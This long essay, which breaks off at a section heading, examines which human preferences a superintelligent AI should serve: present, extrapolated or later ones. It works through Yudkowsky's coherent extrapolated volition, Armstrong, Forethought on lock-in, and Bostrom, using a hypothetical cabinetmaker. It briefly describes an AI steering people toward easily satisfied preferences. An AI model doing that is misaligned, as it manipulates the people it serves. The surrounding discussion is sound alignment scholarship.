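# Coherent extrapolated volition and human values after material abundance: should an AI serve present preferences or revised ones?

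## The choice between present, extrapolated and later preferences

People who work on AI safety often say their goal is to build AI systems that act on human preferences, but this leaves open which preferences they mean. What people want depends partly on the lives they have led, and a sufficiently capable AI could change how people live by making most goods almost free and helping medicine hold off ageing. People who had lived like that for centuries might not want what people want today. So someone has to decide whether the AI serves the preferences people have now, the ones they would have if they knew more and had thought longer, or the ones they come to have after living under the new conditions.

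Suppose Ana, a forty-year-old cabinetmaker, values skilled work above everything else. After two hundred healthy years without need, she would care more about play and friendship and would have given up cabinetmaking. An AI could arrange the world to suit her present values or her later ones, but hardly both. For cabinetmaking to remain a trade, people have to make furniture instead of machines, apprentices have to spend years learning how, and everyone else has to wait for their tables. If the AI favors play instead, machines make the tables and the skill mostly dies out. At forty, Ana finds this second world rather sad when someone describes it to her.

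Ana's present preferences are what she wants now, including what she now wants for a world she has never lived in. Her later preferences are what she actually comes to want once her circumstances have changed. Her extrapolated preferences are a prediction of what she would want if she were better informed, thought better and had developed further, whether or not she ever lives through that development. Her later and extrapolated preferences can differ, because her later preferences are whatever she ends up wanting, whether two hundred easy years make her wiser or only lazier.

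### Preferences and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as Ana's preference for a day in the workshop over a day at the beach. A value is what she holds to be worth caring about, and one value can lie behind many preferences. The difference matters for an AI meant to learn from people's choices, because ranking the workshop first does not reveal whether Ana cares about the wood, the difficulty, the customers or her reputation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss the "thick" content of human values, meaning the description that an idea like craftsmanship contains along with approval. It also argues that some values may have no common measure, in which case a single score for each outcome misrepresents them.

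A terminal value is something a person cares about for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something she cares about because it leads to something else. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether she means to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. If Ana values work because it feeds her and earns her respect, free food removes one of those reasons, and she can drop the workshop without changing what she ultimately cares about. If she values the work itself, dropping it is a change in her terminal values.

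A change in values and a change in circumstances can look identical from outside. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what people call changing preferences, such as habit or fashion, comes from stable preferences under new prices and incomes. On their account, Ana plays more at two hundred and forty than she did at forty because a day of play no longer means giving up a day's earnings, while her values have stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this kind of explanation can cover every case, citing among other things the introspective evidence that adults stop loving what they loved as children. Still, with any evidence about how rich people behave, it is fair to suspect that it reflects their circumstances rather than a change in their values.

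People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they should change. A smoker, for example, may wish that she did not want to smoke. Ana might prefer to die a cabinetmaker than become someone who plays all day. Or she might accept becoming that person if a long and good life led her to it. Her first-order preference for the workshop is the same in both cases, so an AI that recorded only that preference would miss the information most relevant to what to do with her next two centuries.

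### Material abundance and what stays scarce

Material abundance means that the goods and services that can be produced are no longer scarce for anyone. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, describes it as machines doing most or all of human production at almost no cost per additional unit. He expects different things to become scarce, rather than scarcity to disappear. One of his examples is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided that this was a mistake, and went back to hiring more baristas per store, with handwritten notes on the cups. One coffee chain is weak evidence about a world of material abundance, but it does show customers paying for human attention when a machine could supply the drink.

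Some goods stay scarce however much anyone produces. A positional good is one whose worth depends on having more of it than others have. First place in a competition is the pure case, because sharing it would reduce its worth. A Van Gogh painting comes close, because the supply is fixed and the same few people would outbid the rest even if everyone became twice as rich. Vincenzo Alfano and Pietro Maffettone, in *A world without work?*, argue from this that as long as people still want status, cheap production need not reduce the demand for human labour in the long run. When anyone can have a perfect machine-made table, owning one that took a person three months to make becomes a mark of status.

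Abundance therefore separates values that Ana may never have had to distinguish. She can still make good joints, but people probably won't need her to, unless vanity keeps her neighbours wanting her work. Being the best cabinetmaker in town is positional, so it remains as scarce as ever. The older Ana still faces scarcity too, because her friends have only twenty-four hours in a day and other people also want their time.

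### Four instructions for the AI

An AI that *fixes present preferences* takes what Ana wants at forty and keeps acting on it. The trade survives, and if the older Ana complains, the AI treats her complaint as a fault in her. Applied to everyone, this is value lock-in, which fixes one set of values for a very long time. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it more strictly, as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines it by probability instead. Before a lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt others. The paper avoids "can't be altered" because the phrase raises the question of who is able to alter the values, which is hard to answer for beings built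 to dislike alteration. Forethought acknowledges the drawback that its definition no longer distinguishes a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected for ages and would still listen to an argument.

People and institutions tend to change regardless of what their founders wished, but Forethought argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to preserve an institution's values for millions of years. Error-correcting storage would keep a record of the values intact. If engineers learned to copy a whole human mind into a computer, an institution could restart the original copy whenever a hard question came up. In Ana's case, the AI would keep a copy of her at forty and consult it in the year two hundred about what to do with the workshop. Abundance might change Ana's values,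 but it would also make it easier to pay for keeping her earlier ones in force, because a society in which everyone is already rich gives up little by spending heavily on stability.

*The AI acts now on extrapolated preferences.* It predicts what Ana would want if she knew more and had grown up further, and builds for that at once. If it predicts that she would want play, it closes the workshops while she is forty and still loves them. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. Under CEV, the AI acts on humankind's extrapolated wishes where they agree. Ana gains if the prediction is right and she would otherwise have wasted a century finding out. If it is wrong, Ana never becomes the person the AI predicted, so nobody is in a position to correct the mistake.

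An AI could follow preferences as they change, serving Ana's wishes at forty when she is forty and her wishes at two hundred and forty when she reaches that age. This is attractive because nobody ever overrules her, but it does not protect her from value drift. *Value Drift*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses the term for any change over time in the values of a person or an AI system, often in ways that nobody originally intended. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, for change that the people who held the earlier values would not endorse. In this sense, Ana's turn to play is drift if she would be horrified by it at forty, but not if she would accept a long life changing her mind. An AI that only follows her current preferences has no reason to treat these cases differently.

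The AI could hold large decisions open until people have lived in the new conditions. It would deal with hunger and disease immediately but avoid irreversible changes. It would keep enough cabinetmakers in practice that the trade could revive, give Ana her long life, and let her and everyone else make the large decisions later. Yudkowsky wants a little of this inside CEV itself. In a remark quoted in the LessWrong entry on CEV, he says that where extrapolation leads to several end points, the AI should keep acceptable options open rather than choose among them.

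Besides the expense of keeping idle workshops, waiting requires an institution that can stop people from closing off the options, and such an institution needs many of the same mechanisms as lock-in. Forethought suggests aiming for one that is stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Waiting is also not fully neutral, because postponing the choice until people have lived in abundance gives it to people whom abundance has shaped. The older Ana would decide at the end of the two hundred years, and Ana at forty could reasonably object that this settles the matter against her.

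### What Ana wants for that world, and what she would want in it

The phrase "her preferences about the future" can mean either a person's current judgement about a distant situation or the judgement she would make inside it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has worked on how an AI could learn human values, separated the two in 2019 using the example of a well-off person who says, "If I were poor, I would save before I spent," but who would spend before he saved if he became poor. Armstrong also described a man who says that if he were poor he would ask his personal accountant for advice. An AI can set that statement aside because the man has the facts of poverty wrong.

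Ana's life has examples of all three. She says now that she would still want her workshop after two centuries of plenty, but by then she would want to play. If she imagines that customers will still need tables, she has made the accountant mistake, and the AI should tell her so before it records her answer.

Armstrong found a fault with both serious candidates, extrapolated and later preferences. An extrapolated preference is what a person would want in a new situation, so he does not have it now and may never have it. It also depends on how he gets into that situation. Someone ruined by medical bills may want different things from someone who drank his money away or made one bad investment, although all of them are poor. Worse, if an AI serves whatever Ana later comes to want, and also controls how her situation changes, it can lead her to wants that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong thought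 this problem might have a solution, but he did not want an AI to have that kind of influence over the preferences it would go on to maximise.

The current judgement has the opposite defect, because it applies a view to circumstances the view no longer fits. A person can end up angry at his past self, whose preferences still bind him. Ana is in that position at two hundred and forty, living in a town where furniture takes months to arrive because she insisted on it when she was forty. Armstrong did not choose between the two judgements. He asked that any method for working out a person's preferences reach an acceptable outcome whichever one it favours, which is a sensible requirement but does not resolve the hard cases.

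His other suggestion was to avoid such situations where possible. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* he proposed that the AI should automatically penalize worlds in which the ideas behind a strong preference no longer occur together. His central example is a race of beings bred to enjoy slavery. Once they exist, freeing them against their will seems pointless, but it would have been better to build robots without minds. The penalty applies "initially at least", and a person's other preferences and meta-preferences can outweigh it. Armstrong granted that this creates a bias towards the status quo, but he thought the bias was justified.

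A reader gave Armstrong a better argument for the penalty than his own. An AI that brings about whichever world it scores highest will tend to choose worlds it has mistakenly scored too high. Scoring a good world too low only means missing an opportunity, so the AI should guess low when in doubt. Asked about this four years later, Armstrong said he believed he agreed. Another reader objected by reversing the case. If there were a world where everyone was happier than we are and nobody could conceive of liberty, we might hesitate to convert its people to our values, so why should ours be privileged? Armstrong replied that he was trying to work out the values of actual people, so their current values, or their current meta-preferences about future values, get a special place. This accurately describes what his procedure computes, but it gives no reason why Ana's values at forty should bind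 her at two hundred and forty. He said himself that how much change to allow was a separate matter.

Ana's future may partly count as one of the worlds to avoid, because abundance separates skilled work from being useful and earning a living, which now go together. But Armstrong did not mean to penalise every strange future. He did not object to spaceships as long as the morality stayed familiar, and he expected that on reflection he would accept some changes in the human condition that would worry him at first. Whether two centuries of play belong with those changes again depends on Ana's meta-preferences, here her views about changing, and she may not have any.

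### Whether values would change, and whether the change would count

How much the choice between the four instructions matters depends on whether people's values would change under abundance and very long life, and whether such a change should affect what the AI does.

If abundance would not change Ana's preferences, then fixing her present preferences, following them as they change and waiting for later ones would all give her much the same world. Only extrapolation might still differ, since better information can change her mind without abundance. Nobody has tested whether abundance changes preferences, and long life may make values change more or less. A person who lives for centuries has more time to change, but a society whose members do not die no longer changes through the young replacing the old. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest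 source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, and Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. Both concern who holds power, so they provide little evidence about what an old woman in a rich town would care about.

Even a complete answer to the first question would not settle the second. Suppose we knew for certain that Ana would come to prefer play. On the view that philosophers take from David Hume, we can rationally criticise a preference that rests on a false belief or contradicts another preference, but not what someone wants for its own sake. Then neither the present Ana nor the later one is mistaken. Each is right by her own standards and finds the other's life poorer, and neither has more standing because of when she lives. Derek Parfit's view of persons makes the choice harder. If a life is a chain of overlapping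 selves, Ana at two hundred and forty may be nearly as distinct from the present Ana as a stranger is.

Those who think that some changes do carry authority usually look at how the change came about. A value change is legitimate if it happens without manipulation and by a process the person could accept, such as argument or experience. A related test is whether her preferences are reflectively endorsed, meaning that she still accepts them after examining them and how she acquired them. Neither test automatically favours the younger or the older Ana. Either may have adaptive preferences, which a person forms by adjusting to what is available. Ana at forty may love work because she grew up in a world where she had to do it, and at two hundred and forty she may love play because nobody has needed a table from her in a hundred and fifty years.

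## What coherent extrapolated volition says about growing up in better conditions

Both Anas may have taken their tastes from whatever life happened to offer them, so it seems arbitrary for an AI's programmers to side with either. The programmers could instead leave the question to people, as Yudkowsky suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) (2004). He wrote the essay at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to describe what a superintelligent AI should do once someone had worked out how to give it a stable goal. He didn't think deciding what the AI should do was the hardest problem, and he complained that people preferred it because it was fun to argue about. He began charging members of his mailing list ten dollars for forty-eight hours of arguing about what CEV would result in.

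### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision* and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. If a friend who knows where the diamond is gives Fred box A, the friend does what Fred asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong when Fred chooses box A in four ways. Fred is disappointed, and would have been happier with box B. He will later regret his choice, but would have been satisfied with box B. He wanted the diamond, and box A was only his guess about how to get it. If he had known the facts, he would have asked for box B. All four descriptions lead to box B, so in the diamond example it doesn't matter which one we use.

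It does matter in Ana's case. She could know every fact about a life of play and still choose the workshop at forty, but when older, she could look back on a life at the bench with many regrets and on a life of play with none. Her informed choice is an extrapolated preference, while her view in hindsight is a later one. Yudkowsky moves between the two throughout the essay, which causes much of the uncertainty about what CEV implies for people who grow up in abundance.

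In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we want to know what code he would write for a friendly AI. He would need years of education first, and chance events along the way might lead him to write different programs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Still, he already has wishes that bear on the answer. He doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is, but he would not want an AI to turn the whole solar system into paperclips.

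The AI therefore needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*, that estimates Fred's volition from a model of his mind and everything else the AI knows. The name guarantees nothing about the procedure. Yudkowsky points out that someone could give the same name to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defines CEV in a deliberately poetic sentence and then explains each phrase. *Knew more* covers the diamond example. *Thought faster*, which he extends to include thinking better, covers someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. For Ana, these two phrases would mostly correct mistakes, such as the belief that people will still need her tables.

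The phrase *were more the people we wished we were* brings in meta-preferences. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. An AI that can look inside Fred's mind finds that this is a rationalisation and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI models Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is no part of Fred's volition. If Ana similarly wished she cared less about being needed, the AI would model an Ana who cared less and ask that version of her about the workshop.

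Changed conditions of life could enter through the next clause, *had grown up farther together*. Yudkowsky's explanation is mostly about the word "together". Real people develop by talking to and living with others, so the AI has to try to predict those interactions too, and should not model the person Ana would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. He wants the interactions included partly for accuracy and partly because he expects some social forces to make people nicer. CEV might also leave out influences that are not worth including. In his example, it need not search out the most appealing trash-talk television show.

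So "growing up" can differ from what will actually happen to people. If Ana's neighbours would spend the next fifty years watching abusive television, the AI could model those years without it. But Yudkowsky says nothing about the food, housing, work or health of the people who grow up together. The clause allows for a community that matures while everyone works ten hours a day or one in which nobody has to work.

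Yudkowsky's remarks about infants suggest how much this omission could matter. An AI that extrapolated a six-month-old using only the contents of her mind might produce a vastly enhanced infant instead of an adult, because the idea that infants should become adults comes from genes and parents and isn't in the infant's psychology. He uses this to argue against extrapolating each individual separately. But it also means that what a person grows into depends on things outside her mind, which someone has to put into the model. We know roughly what those things are for an infant, but not for a forty-year-old with two hundred years ahead of her.

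Other clauses concern agreement. *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges* means that if humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI leaves the options open until they decide. *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere* concerns how wishes combine. Yudkowsky weighs them by strength and clarity, not only by how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference of sixty percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of ten percent.

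The clause *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* applies people's wishes to the procedure itself. Before working out what Fred wants, the AI works out which of his desires he would want it to consider. The last clause, *interpreted as we wish that interpreted*, allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself entirely.

### Why a distant self may veto more easily than command

Yudkowsky introduces three quantities, which he admits are ad hoc, for judging how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can tell only that there is a thirty percent chance you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the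 explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible, which he distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

Ana's volition could show spread, muddle and distance. If the AI models her next two centuries many times and she ends up preferring play in only two-thirds of the runs, her volition is spread. If she would want whichever her world lacked, workshops or play, it is muddled. The distance depends on what play has become by then. She already understands an afternoon of cards, but a game that takes eighty years to learn might mean nothing to her.

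Yudkowsky defines *coherence* as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, when those wishes are consistent and predictable and no strong disagreement opposes them. The AI should need less coherence to prevent something than to bring something about. As wishes become more distant or less predictable, their weight as reasons to act should fall much faster than their weight as reasons not to act.

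In his example, there is an eighty percent chance that our very distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may not be a good reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake.

Under this rule, the AI should not close the workshops just because a distant Ana would love to play. That would be a command from someone the present Ana hardly understands. If the distant Ana loved cabinetmaking instead, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from burning the last pattern books. But the rule does not guarantee the workshops any customers, and Ana's older self can also veto what she asks for at forty. Suppose she asks the AI to keep machine-made tables out of town for two hundred years so that the trade survives. Her request would narrow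 the whole town's future, so it needs wide agreement, and the older Ana's predictable regret would count heavily against it.

Yudkowsky doesn't think people should treat each other this way. We are bad at extrapolating what our friends would want and too fond of interfering in their lives for their own good, so he thinks a helpful person should do only what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky says an AI needs different precautions because it isn't human, but he doesn't think obedience is always safer. He imagines a genie that tries to warn Fred that his wish will kill him. Fred orders it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him.

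### Fifty predicted years and the time after them

CEV starts with the AI estimating how people's opinions would change as they grew up, so nobody has to live through those years first. Yudkowsky described an ideal procedure for the AI to approximate. It would add knowledge to a detailed model of your mind, have the model think for a year, and look at what your opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. The AI's estimate would be a range. For example, it might be ninety-nine percent confident that between seventy-eight and eighty-two percent of humanity would agree with some proposition. Yudkowsky worried that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person, and that avoiding this might limit or bias the prediction.

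Yudkowsky presents CEV as an *initial dynamic*, meaning a first procedure that uses the estimate mainly to find out which procedure humanity would prefer. It should ultimately write a piece of code that humanity wants to run, and that code might not extrapolate anyone's volition or even be an AI. So the programmers only have to get the first version right enough for it to find its own replacement.

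This is also why Yudkowsky extrapolates humankind collectively. He is open to a later arrangement in which the AI gives each individual what that individual would want. But if the programmers started with that, they would have fixed the rules for how individuals affect each other, and no individual's wishes could change them. He thought a collective procedure could turn itself into an individual one but not the reverse. However, an extrapolated majority can coerce a minority, which one of his questioners, a libertarian, found hard to accept. Yudkowsky, who had been a stricter libertarian himself, replied that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design the procedure this way.

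Yudkowsky imagined CEV running as a "Nice Place to Live", with a small set of simple background rules that people could learn and use. Under the present rules people age, weaken and die, and he wanted the opposite. CEV would play this role for a limited time, to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He guessed that we would want emergency first aid for civilisation, not an AI that decides our future for us. He also thought it should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies and rely on their extrapolated volitions for the answers.

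Eventually people would decide for themselves. A person's present decision always counts for something in her extrapolated volition, but the prediction that she would later be horrified by it may outweigh it. As people learn more and gain experience, their decisions and volitions grow closer, until people can simply vote. Yudkowsky thought this followed from the definition of extrapolated volition and needed no special rule.

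Under CEV, an AI would therefore act on some predictions about what people would want and leave other questions for them to decide later. At forty, Ana gets medicine, safety and perhaps a few rules. The question of the workshops probably stays open, because people's extrapolated wishes about it diverge, and she votes on it herself at two hundred and forty. But Yudkowsky makes the vote depend on people's knowledge, intelligence, experience and wisdom, and two centuries of comfort don't guarantee any of these. If ease has made Ana lazy, her decisions still conflict with her volition, and on his account she isn't ready to vote.

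### The case against fixing present values

Yudkowsky distrusted anyone who proposed to write a list of moral principles into an AI. He complained that they never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. He thought humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over a few thousand years, and found it chilling how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. Some practice that seems normal now will probably look just as bad once our morals improve further. His candidates included sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages and buying mass-manufactured tools. An AI that locks in present values would keep such a practice going forever.

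He then imagined Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might ask whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. Others would be appalled that federal law had decided for every state whether black people counted as people. He inferred that something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify us, because things will get better. He listed possibilities ranging from the abolition of private property to legal rape, some of them apparently chosen to shock the reader.

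The example is good evidence that horror is a poor test of whether a change is bad, but it is not evidence that a horrifying change is an improvement. People in 2000 judge the two centuries by the values they ended up with, and people whose values had changed in the opposite direction would probably also see progress. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* (2025) similarly objects that CEV's results could seem alien or undesirable to us, with no guarantee that we would endorse them now. Yudkowsky would accept this description of his proposal, because he thinks that guaranteeing our present approval would also preserve our mistakes.

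A better argument starts from the advice we would give to someone whose values we think are terrible. The 2004 essay uses the example of al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely fear ruining the future. Neither they nor Yudkowsky, an atheist, would want the other's morality written into an AI. But each side could advise the other to have the AI work out what wiser versions of its programmers, and of everyone else, would want. Yudkowsky's rule was to follow the advice he would give them.

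Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online encyclopedia article, uses the Ancient Greeks for the same purpose. In its example, Greeks who programmed a superintelligence with their own values would have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Letting the AI change and grow wouldn't be enough to solve this, because random change is no improvement, and telling it to move towards liberal democracy assumes that we already know the answer. The Greeks also couldn't simply tell it to compute what is right, because they would have to specify what it should compute.

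The Greeks might have asked the AI to predict what civilisation would think a thousand years later. Arbital rejects this because the AI's own actions would affect those thousand years, and if it did nothing, people might modify their own brains and accidentally reduce themselves to permanent bliss. So the Greeks needed a way to recognise valid changes of mind without knowing where these would lead. The article suggests changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

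This is the strongest part of the case, because it doesn't depend on our values being better than the Greeks'. A Greek who thought he might be wrong about something would have a reason to accept it too. But it only helps with errors that facts, arguments or self-knowledge could correct. If the Greeks would still love a glorious death after gaining all three, CEV would give them glorious deaths, at least where they all agreed. Philosophers disagree about whether people's values would converge if they were idealised in this way, and the next section covers their arguments.

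### What Yudkowsky doubted

In the essay's introduction, Yudkowsky predicted that the text would become obsolete in late June 2004, then noted that it had taken two days. He had noticed that he was mixing up two purposes that need different designs, a first procedure for asking what humanity wants and a pleasant world to live in for a while. This was a narrower correction than the disavowal of CEV that some readers have taken it for. He decided that his rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly to the pleasant world. If the first procedure required too much agreement before anything changed, humanity could get stuck with the programmers' initial guess.

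This demotes the cheesecake rule, which may appear in the first procedure only if it doesn't make the procedure too hard to replace. Ana can't rely on it to protect her workshop, because extrapolated people could abolish the rule along with everything else if they agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky left both versions in the text and added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

He also worried that the procedure would work as designed and still do harm. One safeguard is a *Last Judge*, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The programmers may not adjust the result to suit themselves, since that would amount to taking over the world, but they may refuse to switch the AI on. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody learns anything else about the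 outcome that they could use to steer the next attempt.

The Last Judge has the same difficulty as the visitor from 1800. If Ana at forty were the judge, she would see a town of idle workshops and find it rather sad. She would have to decide whether it was a disaster or an improvement she had not grown into, and she could answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky understood this, and he thought that letting a judge look and letting nobody look were both serious decisions. He left the choice to a theory of AI safety that did not yet exist.

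Humanity might also turn out to want nothing coherent. Yudkowsky expected a fair amount of agreement, since many disputes depend on factual errors or on impulses people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while kindness adds up. But the AI must not force an answer. The programmers might try a slightly different definition of wanting, or extrapolate a little further, and if this fails the AI should shut down safely. Arbital treats partial failure as normal. If people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI prevents them from being turned into paperclips and doesn't intervene over the toppings.

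People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky allowed that perhaps only a fifth of humanity would turn out to care about being nice, and that the rest might vote for a world where anyone with a computer can create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to rule this out by writing a bill of rights into the first procedure, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Arbital's version does allow one check, a single vote on whether the result is too horrible to run, based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power to.

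### Bostrom's restatement and the later retreat

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated CEV in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an example of what he called indirect normativity, in which we specify a process for an AI to find our values instead of writing them in ourselves. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be right more often than we are on most subjects, so we should leave questions to it where we can. He repeated several of Yudkowsky's arguments, including moral growth and the hope that people would have less reason to fight over who programs the AI, since anyone confident that their own views are correct should expect CEV to arrive at them. Bostrom treated the proposal as a schematic that left several things unspecified, including whose wishes count as humanity's.

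In the Arbital article, the AI extrapolates the volition of everyone now alive. The dead and other mammals get no vote unless the extrapolated living choose to give them one. The article defends this partly as fair and partly as a simple line for everyone to agree on. A commenter disagreed, replying that someone with many children might just as fairly want to count future generations. This matters for a future of abundance because people shaped by abundance from birth are not among those the AI extrapolates. They get a say only if the rest of us, as extrapolated, would want them to have one.

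The article also describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if you are extremely confident that you can give it a very complicated goal, but warns against trying this with the first one anybody builds. The first should carry out a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and CEV might be what everyone agrees to attempt with the second. CEV is difficult partly because the goal is open-ended and refers back to itself, and partly because even "know more" is hard to define without relying on the values the AI is supposed to find out.

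A note that Yudkowsky added to the article in 2023 gives an example of how easily someone could get it wrong. Bostrom had suggested settling moral disagreements through a kind of parliament, and the article borrows this to explain how a strong minority might protect animals. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in how the bargaining starts. In Bostrom's original version, if the delegates can't agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose that one person in a hundred sincerely wants to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be a hundred times as bad as a good future would be good. If every other dictator would produce the good future, the expected value of failing to agree is

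0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing at all. The other ninety-nine would then do better to give that one person the entire future in exchange for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that it was probably not something unenhanced humans should attempt in any case.

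Yudkowsky seems to have kept CEV as an ideal but given it up as a plan. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, he set aside alignment with exact human values and said he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. None of his five LessWrong posts between November 2025 and May 2026 has CEV in its title, and one is called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. The titles are weak evidence of what he believes, but they fit the view that choosing an ideal goal can wait.

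### Where abundance could enter

Yudkowsky never requires that people live in abundance, or that the AI imagine them living in it, before their wishes count towards CEV. He comes closest when he lists living without "sandestins", the magical servants in Jack Vance's fantasy stories, among the practices that might one day appal us, and when he mentions the end of private property among the shocks of the future. But he presents these as things the future might contain, not as conditions people must experience before judging it. The definition of CEV therefore doesn't support either the view that values formed in plenty deserve special authority or the view that they are a corruption.

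The extrapolated person does know about abundance. Arbital assumes this when it predicts that a small minority could protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting them once a superintelligence exists. An extrapolated Ana knows that machines will make tables for free and that she will never need the income. But knowing that she will be rich is different from having been rich for two hundred years. She could know every fact about abundance that anyone can write down and still have the tastes of someone who grew up without it.

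Even if abundance arrives, it won't resolve every conflict between people's preferences. The commenter who disputed who should count also considered the reply that there will be too much wealth for anyone to fight over. He thought this was true as long as people just want happy, normal lives. Many people also have preferences about what the world as a whole should be like, such as Ana's wish that cabinetmaking remain a trade, and these conflict however rich everyone is.

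Whether the extrapolation also includes the experience of abundance depends on how somebody models the fifty years of growing up. One team might have the AI imagine fifty years under roughly present conditions, with people working for a living and dying at eighty. Another might have it imagine fifty years in which nobody lacks anything. Both models would satisfy *had grown up farther together*, but they might give different answers about the workshops. Yudkowsky would presumably apply *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* and ask Ana which kind of growing up she would want to count, though she may have no view. He also insists that the extrapolation start from the present self and work upwards, so people who grew up with scarcity would be the first to judge whether plenty would educate or spoil them.

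The later version removes some of this freedom. Arbital lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge with more self-control. It no longer includes growing up together. Two centuries of ease would then count only so far as Ana learned something, heard new arguments or came to know herself better.

Arbital's companion article, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, explains why a mere change of taste would not count. If a pill would make you want to kill people, it doesn't follow that killing would become right once you had taken it. On this theory, what is right depends on what you would conclude from where you are now, and altering you doesn't change that. Two hundred years of plenty could easily act as both a pill and an education. Ana might learn that she had only ever worked to quiet her worries, and she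 might also lose the habit of effort. A perfect extrapolation would keep the first change and discard the second, if it could tell them apart.

Some people who use the term have added abundance to the process. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, describes giving a man everything he wants, freeing him from the need to hold on to power, and letting him make himself wiser and learn any fact he likes. The "coherent" in CEV refers to agreement among many people, but LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that the term is commonly applied to one person. Habryka argues that dictators need much of their apparent cruelty to stay in power, so security would remove the reason for it. Some readers replied that plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake. His version usefully separates what someone wants from what he needs to do to survive, which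 we would like to do for Ana too. But it adds to the 2004 proposal, and it assumes that a person with nothing to fear shows us who he really was, when he might have become someone else.

Under Yudkowsky's original plan, living in abundance would still influence the vote, because the people who eventually vote will have lived in whatever world the AI gave them. Their predicted reactions matter even before then, since he wanted the rules to change now if people will predictably scream later, in the world that CEV is about to create. If CEV makes Ana rich, it helps shape the older Ana whose reaction it is predicting. This is close to Armstrong's worry about an AI that serves preferences it has produced. Yudkowsky noticed that his procedure depended on its own output, and wrote that he was still looking for an order of evaluation that would avoid infinite recursion.

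## Philosophical arguments on whether an idealised self should decide

Since Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, many philosophers have proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were better informed. People often want things that disappoint them, so her actual wants are an unreliable guide, but a list of goods that somebody else drew up might not appeal to her. The proposal is meant to avoid both problems by improving her knowledge first and then deferring to her. If that works, an AI could improve what Ana knows and then ask her about the workshop.

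### From informed desires to an adviser

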